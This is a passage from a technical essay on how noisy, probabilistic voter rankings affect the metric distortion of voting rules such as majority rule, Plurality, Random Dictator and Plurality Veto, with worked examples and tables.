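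g(r) = e^(−λ/r) / (e^(−λ/r) + e^(−λr))

When two candidates are at similar distances from a voter, pairwise quantal voting with λ = 1 is almost identical to Bradley–Terry with θ = 2. If one candidate is 10% farther away, both models give a 54.8% chance that the voter ranks the nearer one higher. But if one candidate is ten times as far away as the other, a voter ranks the farther one higher about once in 100 ballots under Bradley–Terry and only about once in 20,000 under pairwise quantal voting.

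Bradley–Terry is special within this family because its odds multiply: A's odds against C equal A's odds against B times B's odds against C. *Debreu's choice model* (Blavatskyy, 2024) cites a 1965 theorem by Luce and Patrick Suppes that pairwise probabilities obey this rule if and only if every option has a strength. Pairwise quantal voting breaks the rule. At λ = 1, a distance ratio of 2 gives odds of 4.5 to 1, so the rule would require odds of about 20 to 1 for a ratio of 4, but the model gives about 42 to 1.

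For some choices of g and some distances, there may be no distribution over full rankings that produces the pairwise probabilities the formula requires. The 2024 version left constructing such distributions for pairwise quantal voting to future work. The current version drops that model, and its definition of distortion excludes any arrangement of points for which no suitable distribution exists. Plackett–Luce rankings avoid this problem because the top-down draws produce them directly.

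Goyal and Sarmasarkar prove their general results for a whole class of functions g, subject to some conditions on shape, and these conditions are where θ > 1 comes in. Put B at 0 and W at 1 on a line, with a voter at x in between. Under Bradley–Terry, the voter ranks W above B with probability

x^θ / (x^θ + (1 − x)^θ)

A voter 1% of the way from B to W ranks W higher with probability about 0.01% at θ = 2, 1% at θ = 1, and about 9% at θ = 1/2. Plotted against x, the probability is an S-shaped curve when θ is above 1, a straight line when θ equals 1, and a reversed S when θ is below 1. Goyal and Sarmasarkar require the S shape, and also that the probability shrink near B roughly like a power of x with an exponent greater than 1, which for Bradley–Terry is θ. Voters very close to B then almost never rank W higher, and the probability that they do is small even compared with their distance from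 B. With θ below 1, W could get a sizeable vote from people who are almost at B and strongly prefer that B win.

The current version adds the condition on the fall-off, which would exclude pairwise quantal voting because its errors near B vanish faster than any power of x.

### Voters far away and very close

Scale-freeness has some odd consequences for individual voters. With candidates at 0 and 1 on a line and θ = 2, a voter at −100 ranks the nearer candidate first with probability 50.5%. This is reasonable if the voter has only a rough sense of each distance.

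But a voter at −100, on the far left, can tell which of two centrists is closer just by knowing which is further left, however vague their idea of how far away the two are. The model doesn't capture this because it gives the voter a separate error for each candidate. In reality, a voter who overestimates the distance to one centrist will probably overestimate the distance to the other, so much of the error would be shared and wouldn't change their order. I therefore expect the model to make distant voters' rankings too random, at least when politics is close to one-dimensional.

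The same axiom causes problems when distances are small. A voter at distances 0.001 and 0.002 from two candidates ranks the nearer one first with probability 80%, just as if the distances were 1 and 2, even though the candidates may be practically indistinguishable.

Tamuz and colleagues had a related problem with their map of objects. Halving or doubling the whole map changed no probability, which could make the fitting numerically unstable, so they added a small constant to each squared distance. With a constant of 0.01, the voter at distances 0.001 and 0.002 would be at almost exactly 50%, while one at 1 and 2 would stay at about 80%. This seems to describe people better, but it also brings back a unit of distance, and with it the infinite distortion from the example in which all voters are at B and W is right next to them. The choice between B and W hardly matters there, but distortion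 doesn't reflect this because it is a ratio. So as long as we measure by distortion, it is hard to avoid modeling voters as unrealistically precise at short distances.

### Similar candidates

Independence has attracted far more criticism, most of it aimed at Luce's version for first choices. In a 1960 review of Luce's book, the economist Gérard Debreu gave the example of a choice between Debussy's quartet, Beethoven's eighth symphony, and the same symphony with a different conductor. As with the red and blue buses, the second version of the symphony should draw listeners mostly from the first, but Luce's axiom requires it to draw the same proportion from Debussy. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations".

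For a voter at distance 1 from A and 2 from B, with θ = 2, the strengths are in the ratio 4 to 1, and A comes first with probability 80%. If B′, a clone of B at the same distance, is added, the ratio becomes 4 to 1 to 1 and A's probability drops to 67%. With B and four clones on the ballot, it is 44%, so B or one of its clones comes first more often than A does, even though A is half as far from the voter.

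Goyal and Sarmasarkar describe their axiom of independence of other candidates as an extension of Luce's axiom to entire rankings, but it only restricts pairwise probabilities. Those are unaffected here, since the voter still ranks A above B with probability 80%, so the axiom does not cause the problem. Suppose a voter recognises that B and B′ are the same and makes a single decision between A and the pair. The voter ranks A above both with probability 80% and below both otherwise, and a coin flip settles the order of B and B′. The table compares A's position on this voter's ballot with what the Plackett–Luce model predicts.

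| | A first | A second | A last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce | 66.7% | 26.7% | 6.7% |
| Clones kept together | 80% | 0% | 20% |

The two rows have identical pairwise probabilities, and both voters satisfy all three axioms. Debreu's objection therefore applies to how Plackett–Luce draws a ranking, candidate by candidate and without accounting for which candidates are similar. It does not apply to the pairwise axiom. Plackett–Luce also makes A finish last too rarely, because that would require two separate mistakes, one for each clone.

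Some models handle clones better. Wise and Hausman let the random parts of a person's valuations be correlated, so that somebody who overrates B tends to overrate B′ as well. They use normal noise, which gives no simple formula for the probabilities, though they describe their method as computationally feasible. Blavatskyy keeps the strength formula for choices between two options and changes it for three or more. In his model, A would keep 80% of first choices in the example and the two clones would get 10% each. However, his model only describes choosing one option from a list, so it would need a further assumption to produce whole ballots.

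Even the pairwise axiom can fail. A third candidate who campaigns on immigration could make voters care more about where A and B stand on it, and some might then change how they rank the two. Goyal and Sarmasarkar concede that the axiom is "somewhat restrictive" and may not always hold in real data, but they keep it because it makes the analysis much easier. The share of voters who rank W above B is the average of g over the electorate, and g depends only on each voter's distances to those two candidates, regardless of who else is running. One can therefore analyze an election with many candidates as a set of two-candidate contests, and find the worst case for each by choosing where to place the voters.

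## How much can majority rule lose between two candidates?

With two candidates, Plurality, Copeland, Borda and Plurality Veto all elect the candidate whom the majority ranks first. Under deterministic voting, that winner's total distance from the voters can be three times the minimum. If voters make errors, this worst-case ratio can fall by more than half, but too many errors raise it again.

### Distortion when votes are random

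It helps to picture an adversary who wants the voting rule to look bad. Under deterministic voting, the adversary chooses where everybody stands and how voters at equal distances break their ties. In the definition of Goyal and Sarmasarkar, the adversary chooses only the positions. The voters then draw their rankings at random, independently of one another, and the rule picks a winner. Its distortion is the largest value that the adversary can achieve for

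(expected social cost of the winner) / (social cost of the best candidate)

The expectation is over the voters' errors and any randomness in the voting rule. Social cost still depends on the true distances, so errors can change who wins without affecting which candidate has the lowest social cost.

Most of the results are for the large-election limit, in which the number of voters n goes to infinity while the number of candidates m stays fixed. Random variation in the vote shares then becomes negligible, so it is enough to compute the expected shares. For example, if the probability of ranking W above B averages 50.1% across the electorate, W is almost certain to beat B once there are enough voters.

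The definition has two versions. In the first, voters draw their ballots from the Plackett–Luce model. The second fixes only the pairwise probabilities and lets the adversary pick any distribution over full rankings that agrees with them. Plackett–Luce is one such distribution, so a guarantee proved for the second version also applies to it, but a bad example constructed for the second version may not. With two candidates, a ranking is a single pairwise comparison, so the two versions are the same. They differ when there are more candidates, as in the next two sections.

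This resembles smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed to explain why the simplex algorithm for linear programming is usually fast even though contrived inputs make it slow. An adversary picks the worst input, and the algorithm is then evaluated on that input with a little random noise added. Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022) apply this idea to voting in *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*. The adversary fixes every ballot, noise changes each ballot independently, and they check whether a voting rule satisfies a given axiom on the resulting ballots. In a similar 2020 model by Lirong Xia, the adversary chooses a type for each voter, and the voter's ballot is drawn from that type's distribution.

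Smoothed analysis of distortion would randomise the positions themselves, as Goyal and Sarmasarkar point out, and would compare the winner with whichever candidate is best after the perturbation. In their model the positions are fixed, so the winner is always compared with the same best candidate.

In a large election, using perceived rather than true distances would make little difference. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, note that noise with an average of zero cancels out over many voters, so a candidate's total utility is nearly the same with or without it. A similar argument works for distances. The model in effect multiplies each distance by a random factor whose average is the same for every voter and candidate (0.89 at θ = 2). Perceived distances would therefore shrink every candidate's total by about the same proportion and leave the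 ratios between totals nearly unchanged.

### Support per unit of distance

Put the better candidate B at 0 and W at 1 on a line, and suppose for now that all voters are somewhere in between. A voter at x supports W with probability

x^θ / (x^θ + (1 − x)^θ)

If the voters' average position is a, their average distance is a from B and 1 − a from W, so the ratio of W's average distance to B's is 1/a − 1. The worst case places the voters as close to B as possible on average while still giving W half of the expected vote. Moving a voter from B to x adds x to the total distance from B and gives W some support. The worst case therefore moves just enough voters to the position where W gets the most support per unit of distance from B, and leaves the rest at B.

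Let G be the largest value of support divided by x. No voter's support for W exceeds G × x, so W's expected share is at most G × a. If that share is at least one half, a is at least 1/(2G), and

cost(W) / cost(B) ≤ 2G − 1

At θ = 2, support per unit of distance is

x / (x² + (1 − x)²) = 1 / (2x + 1/x − 2)

The sum 2x + 1/x is smallest at x = 1/√2, or about 0.707, where it equals 2√2. This gives G = 1/(2√2 − 2) = (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.207. The bound is therefore 2G − 1 = √2, or about 1.414.

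An election can get this bad when 58.6% of the voters are at 0.707 and the rest are at B. The first group supports W with probability 85.4% and the second never does, so W's expected share is 0.586 × 0.854, or 50%. The voters' average distance is 0.414 from B and 0.586 from W, which is 1.414 times as far. Moving a few more voters from B to 0.707 gives W a slight expected lead, which is enough to win a very large election.

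The worst case for deterministic voting is harmless under this model. Suppose half the voters are at B and the other half are at 0.51. Accurate votes would produce a tie, and a tiny change would let W win even though its total distance from the voters is almost three times B's. With noisy votes at θ = 2, voters at 0.51 support W only 52% of the time, so W's expected share is 26%.

For other values of θ, setting the derivative to zero shows that at the best x, the voter ranks B first anyway with probability (1 − x)/θ. The best x falls from 0.71 at θ = 2 to 0.64 at θ = 4 and 0.58 at θ = 10, and it approaches the midpoint as the noise disappears. G then approaches 2, which recovers the distortion of 3.

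So far, the voters have all been on the line between the candidates. At θ = 2, the bound of √2 holds in any metric space, and there is a short proof. Take a voter at distance b from B and w from W, who supports W with probability p, and let D be the distance between the candidates. Then

w ≤ √2 × b + (1 − 2p) × D

Averaging over all voters turns p into W's expected share. If that share is at least one half, the last term is zero or negative, so W's average cost is at most √2 times B's.

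To check the inequality, note that 1 − 2p = (w² − b²)/(w² + b²). If the voter is closer to B, this fraction is positive, and D is at least w − b by the triangle inequality. Substituting w − b for D and multiplying out, the right-hand side exceeds the left by at least

(√2 − 1) × b × (w − (1 + √2) × b)² / (w² + b²)

which is never negative. If the voter is closer to W, the fraction is negative, D is at most w + b, and the difference again contains a square.

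For general θ, Goyal and Sarmasarkar look for the mix of voters that minimises B's cost relative to W's, subject to the triangle inequality and to W getting the required share of the vote. For a fixed list of possible positions, this reduces to a linear program in which only two constraints matter apart from the non-negativity of the voter fractions. Such a program has an optimal solution with at most two non-zero fractions, so the worst case needs at most two kinds of voters. Above, these were voters at 0.707 and voters at B.

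### Voters behind the better candidate

The square in the proof is zero when w = (1 + √2) × b. On the line, this is a voter at −0.707, on the far side of B from W. At θ = 2, such voters are as useful to the adversary as voters at B. With more noise, they are more useful than voters at B, and the formula 2G − 1 no longer gives the distortion.

When θ = 1.5, a voter at −0.83 loses one unit if W wins instead of B, exactly as much as a voter at B. But the voter at −0.83 ranks W first 23% of the time, while a voter at B never does. Moving voters behind B therefore gives W some votes without reducing their loss if W wins. It also adds the same amount to both candidates' costs, which pulls the ratio towards 1. At low θ, the extra votes outweigh this effect, so the adversary benefits from the move.

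The table shows the distortion of majority rule between two candidates and an arrangement that reaches it in the limit. Goyal and Sarmasarkar report the values for θ up to 4, and the value for θ = 10 follows from the formula 2G − 1.

| θ | Distortion | Worst arrangement, with B at 0 and W at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.46 | 35% of voters at 0.88, 65% at −0.81 |
| 1.5 | 1.43 | 42% at 0.78, 58% at −0.83 |
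| 2 | 1.41 | 59% at 0.71, 41% at 0 |
| 4 | 1.84 | 55% at 0.64, 45% at 0 |
| 10 | 2.32 | 52% at 0.58, 48% at 0 |
| No noise | 3 | Half just past 0.5, half at 0 |

The failures at the two ends of the table have different causes. At high θ, W wins because a slim majority is slightly closer to W, although a large minority strongly prefers B. Accurate voters would also elect W. At θ = 1.5, accurate voters would have elected B with 58% of the vote, and W wins only because B's supporters make so many errors. The model probably makes these voters too random when politics is close to one-dimensional, so the low-θ figures may be too pessimistic in that case.

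No value of θ gives a distortion below √2. If half the voters are at 0.707 and half at −0.707, voters in the first group are 2.41 times as far from B as from W, and voters in the second are 2.41 times as far from W as from B. The two groups' errors therefore mirror each other for every θ, and the expected vote is tied. The average distance is 0.707 from B and 1 from W, so if a slight shift in the voters' positions makes W win, the ratio is √2. Since θ = 2 reaches this minimum, it is the best noise level for majority rule with two candidates.

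The formula 2G − 1 is exact from θ = 2 upwards. It gives 1.24 at θ = 1.5 and 1.10 at θ = 1.2, which can't be right because both are below √2. Goyal and Sarmasarkar's general test for when voters behind B can be ignored guarantees that the formula is exact only from θ = 2.11, but the test is sufficient, not necessary.

The first version of their paper, from May 2024, used a looser formula for voters behind B. That formula also gives √2 at θ = 2, but it gives 1.67 instead of 1.43 at θ = 1.5 and about 2.07 instead of 1.46 at θ = 1.2. The first version also described a bad example to match the formula, with some voters behind B and the rest at B. With two candidates at θ = 1.5, however, the group behind B would have to be several times larger than the whole electorate. The current version replaces the formula with the two-location calculation.

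As θ approaches 0, the distortion grows without limit. Suppose 1% of voters are at W and the other 99% are very close to B. With enough noise, the 99% split their votes almost evenly. The 1% always vote for W because their distance from it is zero, so they decide the election. The assumption that θ > 1 excludes this case.

A modest change in the shape of the noise has little effect on the distortion. Under pairwise quantal voting with λ = 1, which resembles the Bradley–Terry model with θ = 2 when the candidates are at similar distances, G is about 1.25 and the distortion is 1.50.

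Goyal and Sarmasarkar prove that, with two candidates, no deterministic rule satisfying some mild conditions can do better than majority rule. The figures in the table are therefore lower limits for a wide class of rules, much as 3 is for deterministic voting.

### Why some noise helps

Under deterministic voting, a voter who barely prefers W counts as much as one who strongly prefers B. Under noisy voting with θ = 2, a voter at 0.51 gives W 0.04 more votes than B in expectation, and a voter at 0.707 gives W 0.71 more. A voter at B always gives B a full vote. In a large election, majority rule therefore behaves like a weighted vote in which stronger preferences count more, even though voters don't report how strong their preferences are.

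Errors can lower the distortion only if they are more common among voters who are nearly indifferent. Suppose instead that every voter, however strong their preference, votes for the farther candidate 10% of the time. If 51% of voters are closer to W, W's expected share falls to 50.8%, so W still wins a large election and the distortion stays at 3.

An alternative is to ask voters directly how strong their preferences are. In *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice*, Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu (2019) assume that voters rank accurately and that the rule also receives some information about their distance ratios. A ratio shows how many times farther a voter is from one candidate than from the other, but not the distances themselves, so a voter close to both candidates can look the same as one far from both. They suggest that campaign donations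 or rally attendance could give a rough idea of preference strength.

| What the rule knows about each voter | Best guarantee with two candidates |
|---|---|
| Which candidate is nearer | 3 |
| The same, but only if the other is at least twice as far away | 2 |
| Which is nearer, and whether the other is more than 2.41 times as far away | 1.83 |
| The exact ratio of the distances | √2, or 1.41 |

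The rule in the second row does better by using less information. It ignores everyone whose preference is weaker than 2 to 1, which removes the voters near the midpoint who cause the distortion of 3. The rule in the third row counts everyone but gives voters with strong preferences 2.41 times the weight of the others.

Abramowitz and colleagues prove that √2 is the best guarantee between two candidates for any deterministic rule that knows every voter's exact distance ratio, using the same arrangement of voters at 0.707 and −0.707 as above. Majority rule on noisy ballots therefore does as well at θ = 2 as the best such rule. Each ballot contains only one bit, but across a large electorate the errors provide enough information about the ratios. For more than two candidates, Abramowitz and colleagues' guarantee with exact ratios is 2.

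I don't think this is a reason to want careless voters. The result concerns the worst arrangement for each θ, and in many elections accurate votes would already pick the better candidate. It also depends on θ being close to 2, and a society cannot choose θ. But the comparison suggests that some pessimism about majority rule comes from assuming that people with almost no preference between two candidates all vote the same way.

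A very small amount of noise barely lowers the distortion. At θ = 100, a voter ranks the nearer candidate first more than 99.99% of the time when the other is 10% farther away, and the distortion is still 2.88. Flanigan and colleagues found a similar pattern for axioms. Slight noise helps when a voting rule fails only near ties, as when a small group of voters can change the result by misreporting their rankings. It doesn't help when the rule fails on a whole region of ballots, because the adversary can start well inside that region. The bad examples for majority rule also survive slight noise, because moving the voters a bit farther past the midpoint gives W a safe majority and only slightly lowers the cost ratio. In the 2024 version of their paper, Goyal and Sarmasarkar also suggested that smoothed analysis with small noise was unlikely to reveal much about distortion, because their plots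 showed no abrupt change as θ increased.

### How many voters does the limit need?

In a finite election, a candidate can win by luck. Suppose θ = 2, 60% of the voters are 0.707 of the way from B to W, and the rest are at B. W's expected share is 51.2%, though the voters' total distance to W is 1.36 times their total distance to B. With 1,000 voters, W wins about 91% of the time. With 10,000, W's expected lead is more than four standard deviations, so W is almost certain to win.

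Goyal and Sarmasarkar prove a bound for every election with at least m² voters, so at least four with two candidates. The proof chooses a small margin δ and considers two cases. If W's expected share is at least (1 − δ)/2, the argument about costs still applies in a slightly weaker form, and at θ = 2 it limits the ratio to 2G/(1 − δ) − 1. If the expected share is lower, W can win only if its actual share exceeds its expected share by more than δ/2. A Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a sum of independent random votes is far from its mean, then shows that W's probability of winning falls roughly like e^(−nδ²/4).

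In the second case, W's cost could be many times B's if hardly anyone is expected to vote for W. But this ratio grows at most in proportion to 1/(W's expected vote share), and the bound on W's probability of winning contains a factor proportional to that share. These two factors cancel, so the result holds even when W is an extremely bad candidate.

A smaller δ improves the first part of the bound and worsens the second, so the best choice depends on n. With two candidates and θ = 2, the constants in the 2024 version give these limits:

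| Voters | Distortion is at most |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.73 |
| 1,000 | 1.81 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.43 |
| Limit | 1.41 |

By this measure, a town election is fairly close to the limit, but a committee is not. These are upper bounds, so they do not show that small elections are actually worse. With a single voter and θ = 2, for instance, direct calculation gives an expected cost of at most 1.21 times the minimum.

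Goyal and Sarmasarkar's bound avoids a problem that Flanigan and colleagues describe in earlier work on smoothed voting. Those results assume that noise can turn any ballot into any other with at least a fixed minimum probability, and they can require an enormous number of voters when that minimum is tiny. Under the Mallows model, the probability of completely reversing a ballot shrinks exponentially with the square of the number of candidates. The new bound needs no such minimum, and it holds even though voters standing at B never rank W first.

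## Why do rules based on top and bottom choices get worse as candidates are added?

With more than two candidates, the rules no longer pick the same winner, and noise affects them differently. Plurality and Random Dictator use only first choices, and Plurality Veto adds one veto per voter. Under deterministic voting with m candidates, Plurality has a distortion of 2m − 1, and the other two rules have a distortion of 3. In the distance model with a fixed θ, all three distortions grow without limit as m increases, though at very different rates.

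### Plurality

As under deterministic voting, a Plurality winner W must have at least 1/m of the voters on its side against the best candidate B. The argument for two candidates then carries over with 1/m in place of one half. With G again the most support W can get per unit of distance from B,

cost(W) / cost(B) ≤ mG − 1

Voters who support B can make this formula fail only when there is a lot of noise. With four candidates, Goyal and Sarmasarkar's test rules this out when θ is 1.21 or higher.

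For ten candidates and θ = 2, G is 1.207 and the bound is about 11, compared with 19 under deterministic voting. The bound is reached when W is at 1, the nine other candidates are on a tiny circle around 0, 11.7% of the voters are at 0.707, and the rest are at the centre of the circle. A voter at 0.707 ranks W above any given one of the other candidates with probability 85.4%, which can give W 10% of all first places. Each of the other nine then also gets 10%, so a few extra voters at W make W win. The voters' average distance is 0.917 to W and 0.083 to each of the other candidates.

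| θ | 4 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 15.6 |
| No noise | 7 | 19 |

These figures are exact only if the adversary may choose any distribution over rankings with the right pairwise probabilities. In the example, every voter at 0.707 has to rank W either above all nine good candidates or below all nine. Under Plackett–Luce, W instead competes with all nine for first place in these voters' rankings and comes first only 39% of the time, which gives it less than 5% of the total vote.

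For exact Plackett–Luce rankings, the adversary has to move the undecided voters closer to W. Goyal and Sarmasarkar place them at 1 − m^(−1/θ), which is enough to prove that the distortion still grows in proportion to m. With ten candidates and θ = 2, this placement gives a ratio of 4.0, but moving the same voters to 0.95 raises it to 9.3. The distortion under Plackett–Luce therefore lies between 9.3 and 11.1.

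In an even simpler example, slightly more than 1/m of the voters are exactly at W, and the rest are divided equally among the positions of the m − 1 good candidates. Every voter shares a position with a candidate and is certain to rank that candidate first, so W wins at every θ, even though its total distance is about m − 1 times the minimum.

So Plurality's linear growth comes from vote splitting and occurs even without noise. In an example from *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), a candidate who leads by 62 votes to 38 loses once a clone enters and takes 34 of the 62. Tideman introduced the axiom of independence of clones in 1987 to formalise this weakness (Goto, 2026, *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance*).

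### Random Dictator

Vote splitting can't hurt Random Dictator in the same way, because a group of similar candidates keeps the same combined chance of winning however its supporters divide their votes. Random Dictator has a different problem: a single voter decides the election, and that voter may have made a mistake.

Put B at 0 and all m − 1 rivals at 1. All voters but one stand at B, and the last one stands at a small distance t from B, towards the rivals. The voters at B always choose B. The stray voter chooses one of the rivals with probability

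Q = (m − 1)t^θ / ((1 − t)^θ + (m − 1)t^θ)

The lottery picks the stray voter with probability 1/n. If a rival then wins, the total distance is n − t instead of t. The loss is about n/t times the minimum and its probability is Q/n, so n cancels out, and in a large election the expected ratio is

1 + Q/t

Goyal and Sarmasarkar set t = (m − 1)^(−1/θ), which makes (m − 1)t^θ equal to 1. Since (1 − t)^θ is less than 1, Q is more than one half, and the distortion is at least

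1 + (m − 1)^(1/θ) / 2

With 101 candidates and θ = 2, the stray voter is at 0.1 and the bound is 6. The exact ratio is 6.5, because Q is actually 55%.

In an election with 1,000 voters, a rival wins about once in 1,800 draws, but its total distance is then almost 10,000 times B's. The high expected ratio does not depend on a single voter, since it is still 5.4 if all voters stand at 0.1. Everybody is nine times as close to B as to any rival in that case, but Random Dictator elects B only 45% of the time because there are 100 rivals, each with 1/81 of B's strength. Against one rival, B would win 98.8% of the time.

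When voters rank candidates deterministically, such clear preferences lower Random Dictator's worst-case distortion. Anshelevich and Postl call voters α-decisive if their first choice is less than α times as far away as their second, and prove that the distortion is then at most 2 + α. If each voter's favourite is one-ninth as far away as their second choice, the bound is about 2.1. With noise and enough candidates, the distortion can exceed this bound even when voters are decisive.

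The result is worse if the adversary can choose how errors combine. Suppose the stray voter always ranks a random rival first and B second. Each of the 100 rivals then beats B on 1% of ballots, the rate the Bradley–Terry formula gives for a voter about ten times as close to B as to each rival. Exactly one rival beats B on each ballot, so the probabilities add up to 100% and B never comes first. Goyal and Sarmasarkar get a lower bound of 2 + (m − 2)^(1/θ) this way, or about 12 in the example.

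Their upper bound is much higher. A rival A wins with at most the average probability that a voter ranks A above B, and the definition of G limits this to G times the voters' average distance from B, divided by the distance between A and B. If A does win, each voter loses at most the distance between A and B. The two distances between A and B cancel, so each rival adds at most G to the expected ratio, and the distortion is at most

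1 + (m − 1)G

This is linear in m and gives 122 in the example.

A small repair to the proof for deterministic voting closes most of this gap. If the lottery picks voter j, whose first choice is F, any voter i has

d(i, F) ≤ d(i, B) + d(j, B) + d(j, F)

An accurate voter j has d(j, F) ≤ d(j, B), and averaging over all voters gives 3. A noisy voter can choose a candidate farther away than B, but only rarely. If a rival is k times as far from j as B is, j ranks it above B with probability below k^(−θ). So any candidate who is j's first choice with probability q can be at most q^(−1/θ) times as far away as B. The expected distance from j to j's first choice is therefore at most

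d(j, B) × (the sum of q^(1 − 1/θ) over all m candidates)

The probabilities add up to 1, so this sum is largest when each of them is 1/m, where it equals m^(1/θ). Hence Random Dictator's distortion is at most

2 + m^(1/θ)

whichever way the errors combine, and for any number of voters. In the example the limit is 12.05, and the adversary's best construction reaches 11.95. The correct rate of growth for any fixed θ above 1 is therefore m^(1/θ), not m.

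### Why does the value 3 come back?

As θ goes to infinity with the number of candidates fixed, voters become accurate, m^(1/θ) approaches 1, and the upper bound approaches 3, as expected. The line example also reaches 3 in this limit, because a stray voter just past the midpoint is almost certain to choose a rival, so Q/t approaches 2. The simplified bound 1 + (m − 1)^(1/θ)/2 approaches only 1.5, because it uses a value of t that does not suit accurate voters.

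If θ is fixed and m increases instead, m^(1/θ) grows without limit, however large θ is. A large θ makes a mistake about any one distant rival very unlikely, but with enough rivals the voter will probably make a mistake about at least one. Since m^(1/θ) = e^(ln m / θ), deterministic voting is a good approximation only when θ is large compared with ln m.

This can take many candidates when θ is large. If the adversary controls how errors combine, the distortion reaches 5 with 11 candidates at θ = 2, 83 at θ = 4, and about 59,000 at θ = 10.

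Noise can help when there are few candidates. At θ = 2 under Plackett–Luce, the line example gives a ratio of (√m + 3)/2 when the stray voter is in the best position. For two candidates this is 2.2, which is also the upper bound 1 + G, so Random Dictator does better than its ratio of 3 under deterministic voting. The ratio in the example exceeds 3 only with ten or more candidates.

### Plurality Veto

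Plurality Veto doesn't use a lottery, so a few stray voters can't decide the election. But B needs enough first-place votes to survive the vetoes, and noise can take away most of those votes.

Goyal and Sarmasarkar again place B at 0 and all rivals at 1, with two groups of voters. A fraction s stands at the rivals and everyone else stands at distance s from B, where

s = m^(−1/(1+θ))

With 1,000 candidates and θ = 2, s is 0.1. The election then goes as follows.

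1. The 90% of voters near B are nine times as close to B as to the rivals. Each rival has 1/81 of B's strength, but all 999 together have about 12 times B's strength, so these voters rank B first only 7.5% of the time. B gets 6.75% of all first places.
2. The 10% of voters at the rivals rank every rival above B, so B is last on all their ballots.
3. Each of these voters takes a point from B when their turn comes, unless B has none left. They cast more vetoes than B has points, so B is eliminated whatever the order of the voters.

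A rival wins even though its total distance is 4.3 times B's. B's last places are accurate, because voters located at the rivals are certain to rank B last. The noise only removes first places that B would have received from the other group. If everyone voted accurately, B would start with 90% of the points and win easily.

For large m, the cost ratio is about half of m^(1/(1+θ)), so Plurality Veto's distortion grows at least as fast as m^(1/(1+θ)). At θ = 2, this lower bound grows like the cube root of m, while Random Dictator's distortion grows like the square root of m.

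The lower bound is weak for elections of ordinary size. At θ = 2, even with the best choice of both groups, the arrangement gives a ratio of 2.4 for 101 candidates, and the ratio exceeds 3 only with about 200 or more. Goyal and Sarmasarkar give no upper bound for Plurality Veto, so worse arrangements may exist, and it is not known whether Plurality Veto does better than Random Dictator here.

### Is it the noise or the clones?

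All these constructions put many candidates at or near one point. Plackett–Luce gives 100 clones together 100 times the strength of one, so much of the growth could come from this doubtful feature of the model rather than from noisy voting itself.

One way to test this is to leave the candidates as they are but have voters rank clones next to each other, which doesn't change any pairwise probability.

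In the line example for Random Dictator, the stray voter then makes one decision between B and the whole group of rivals. The expected ratio is at most 1 + G, or 2.2 at θ = 2, however many rivals there are. With all rivals at one point, Plurality Veto reduces to a majority vote between B and the group, and its ratio is at most 1.4. So in both examples, the ratio grows only because of the clones' combined weight.

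Plurality gets worse instead. The good candidates are now the ones at the same point, and their combined weight was taking first places away from W. Without that weight, voters at 0.707 rank W first 85.4% of the time, as in the adversary's construction. With ten candidates, plurality's ratio rises from 9.3 to 11.1.

But we can also keep the Plackett–Luce voters and move the candidates apart. Suppose B is at the hub of a wheel and each rival is at the end of its own spoke of length 1, with every route between spokes passing through the hub. The rivals are then at distance 2 from each other, so they are less similar to one another than to B. The stray voter is on a separate spoke, at distance 0.1 from B and 1.1 from every rival. With 101 candidates and θ = 2, the voter still chooses a rival 45% of the time, and Random Dictator's expected ratio is 5.5, not much less than the 6.5 in the line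 example.

Clones are therefore convenient for this result but not necessary. Random Dictator does badly whenever there are many bad candidates and voters make independent errors about them.

For Plurality Veto to eliminate B, the rivals must have more in common than they do on the wheel, where a voter at one rival is closer to B than to any other rival and so has no reason to rank B last. But the rivals don't have to be identical. Suppose each rival is at distance 0.5 from a point C and 1 from every other rival, while B is at distance 1 from C and 1.5 from every rival. With 1,000 candidates and θ = 2, if 14% of the voters are at C and the rest are a quarter of the way from B to C, B gets 2.1% of the first places and 2.3% of the last places. B is therefore eliminated again, and the ratio is 3.2. The last places are partly random here, since a voter at C ranks B last only 16% of the time.

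The wheel also shows that noise can make B lose under Plurality without ordinary vote splitting. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, 10% of the voters are at one rival W, and the rest are at distance 0.1 from B on a spoke of their own. B is by far the closest candidate to 90% of the voters, but their errors scatter most of their first choices over the rivals. B gets 9.7% of the vote and loses to W, which gets 10.1% even though its total distance from the voters is 5.2 times B's.

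The table compares the examples for 1,000 candidates at θ = 2. Each entry is the ratio in one example, so the rule's worst case can be higher.

| Rule | Clones, Plackett–Luce voters | Clones, voters treat them as one option | Candidates spread out, Plackett–Luce voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 999 | 1,206 | 5.2 |
| Random Dictator | 17 | 2.2 | 16 |
| Plurality Veto | 5.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The three rules get worse for different reasons. Plurality gets worse quickly because similar good candidates split the vote, while noise adds a much slower decline. Random Dictator gets worse almost entirely because voters make independent errors about many rivals. Plurality Veto gets worse only if voters make such errors and B also looks worse to some voters than nearly every other candidate.

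No published result seems to separate these effects in the distance model. The closest evidence is from the related utility model, where Alipour and Goyal prove that both Random Dictator and Plurality Veto get worse as the number of candidates m grows. Their proofs use rival candidates whom voters value differently.

Spreading the candidates out doesn't make the model's errors realistic, however. The examples still depend on voters sometimes ranking a candidate first who is ten times as far away as another. How often this happens depends on the tail of the noise, about which pairwise comparisons between similar candidates reveal little. For a general function g in place of Bradley–Terry, where g(r) is the probability of ranking A above B when B is r times as far away, the adversary's lower bound for Random Dictator is

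2 + 1 / g⁻¹(1/(m − 1))

With about 10,000 candidates, this is 102 under Bradley–Terry at θ = 2. Under pairwise quantal voting with λ = 1, where large errors are much rarer, it is 11. It still grows without bound as m increases, because any positive chance of a mistake adds up over enough candidates.

It is easier to check whether voters treat similar candidates as one option, because ballots contain evidence of it. Two candidates are perfect clones in Tideman's sense if no voter ranks anyone between them. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) reports 34 such pairs in a figure skating dataset and 1,240 in a deliberation dataset.

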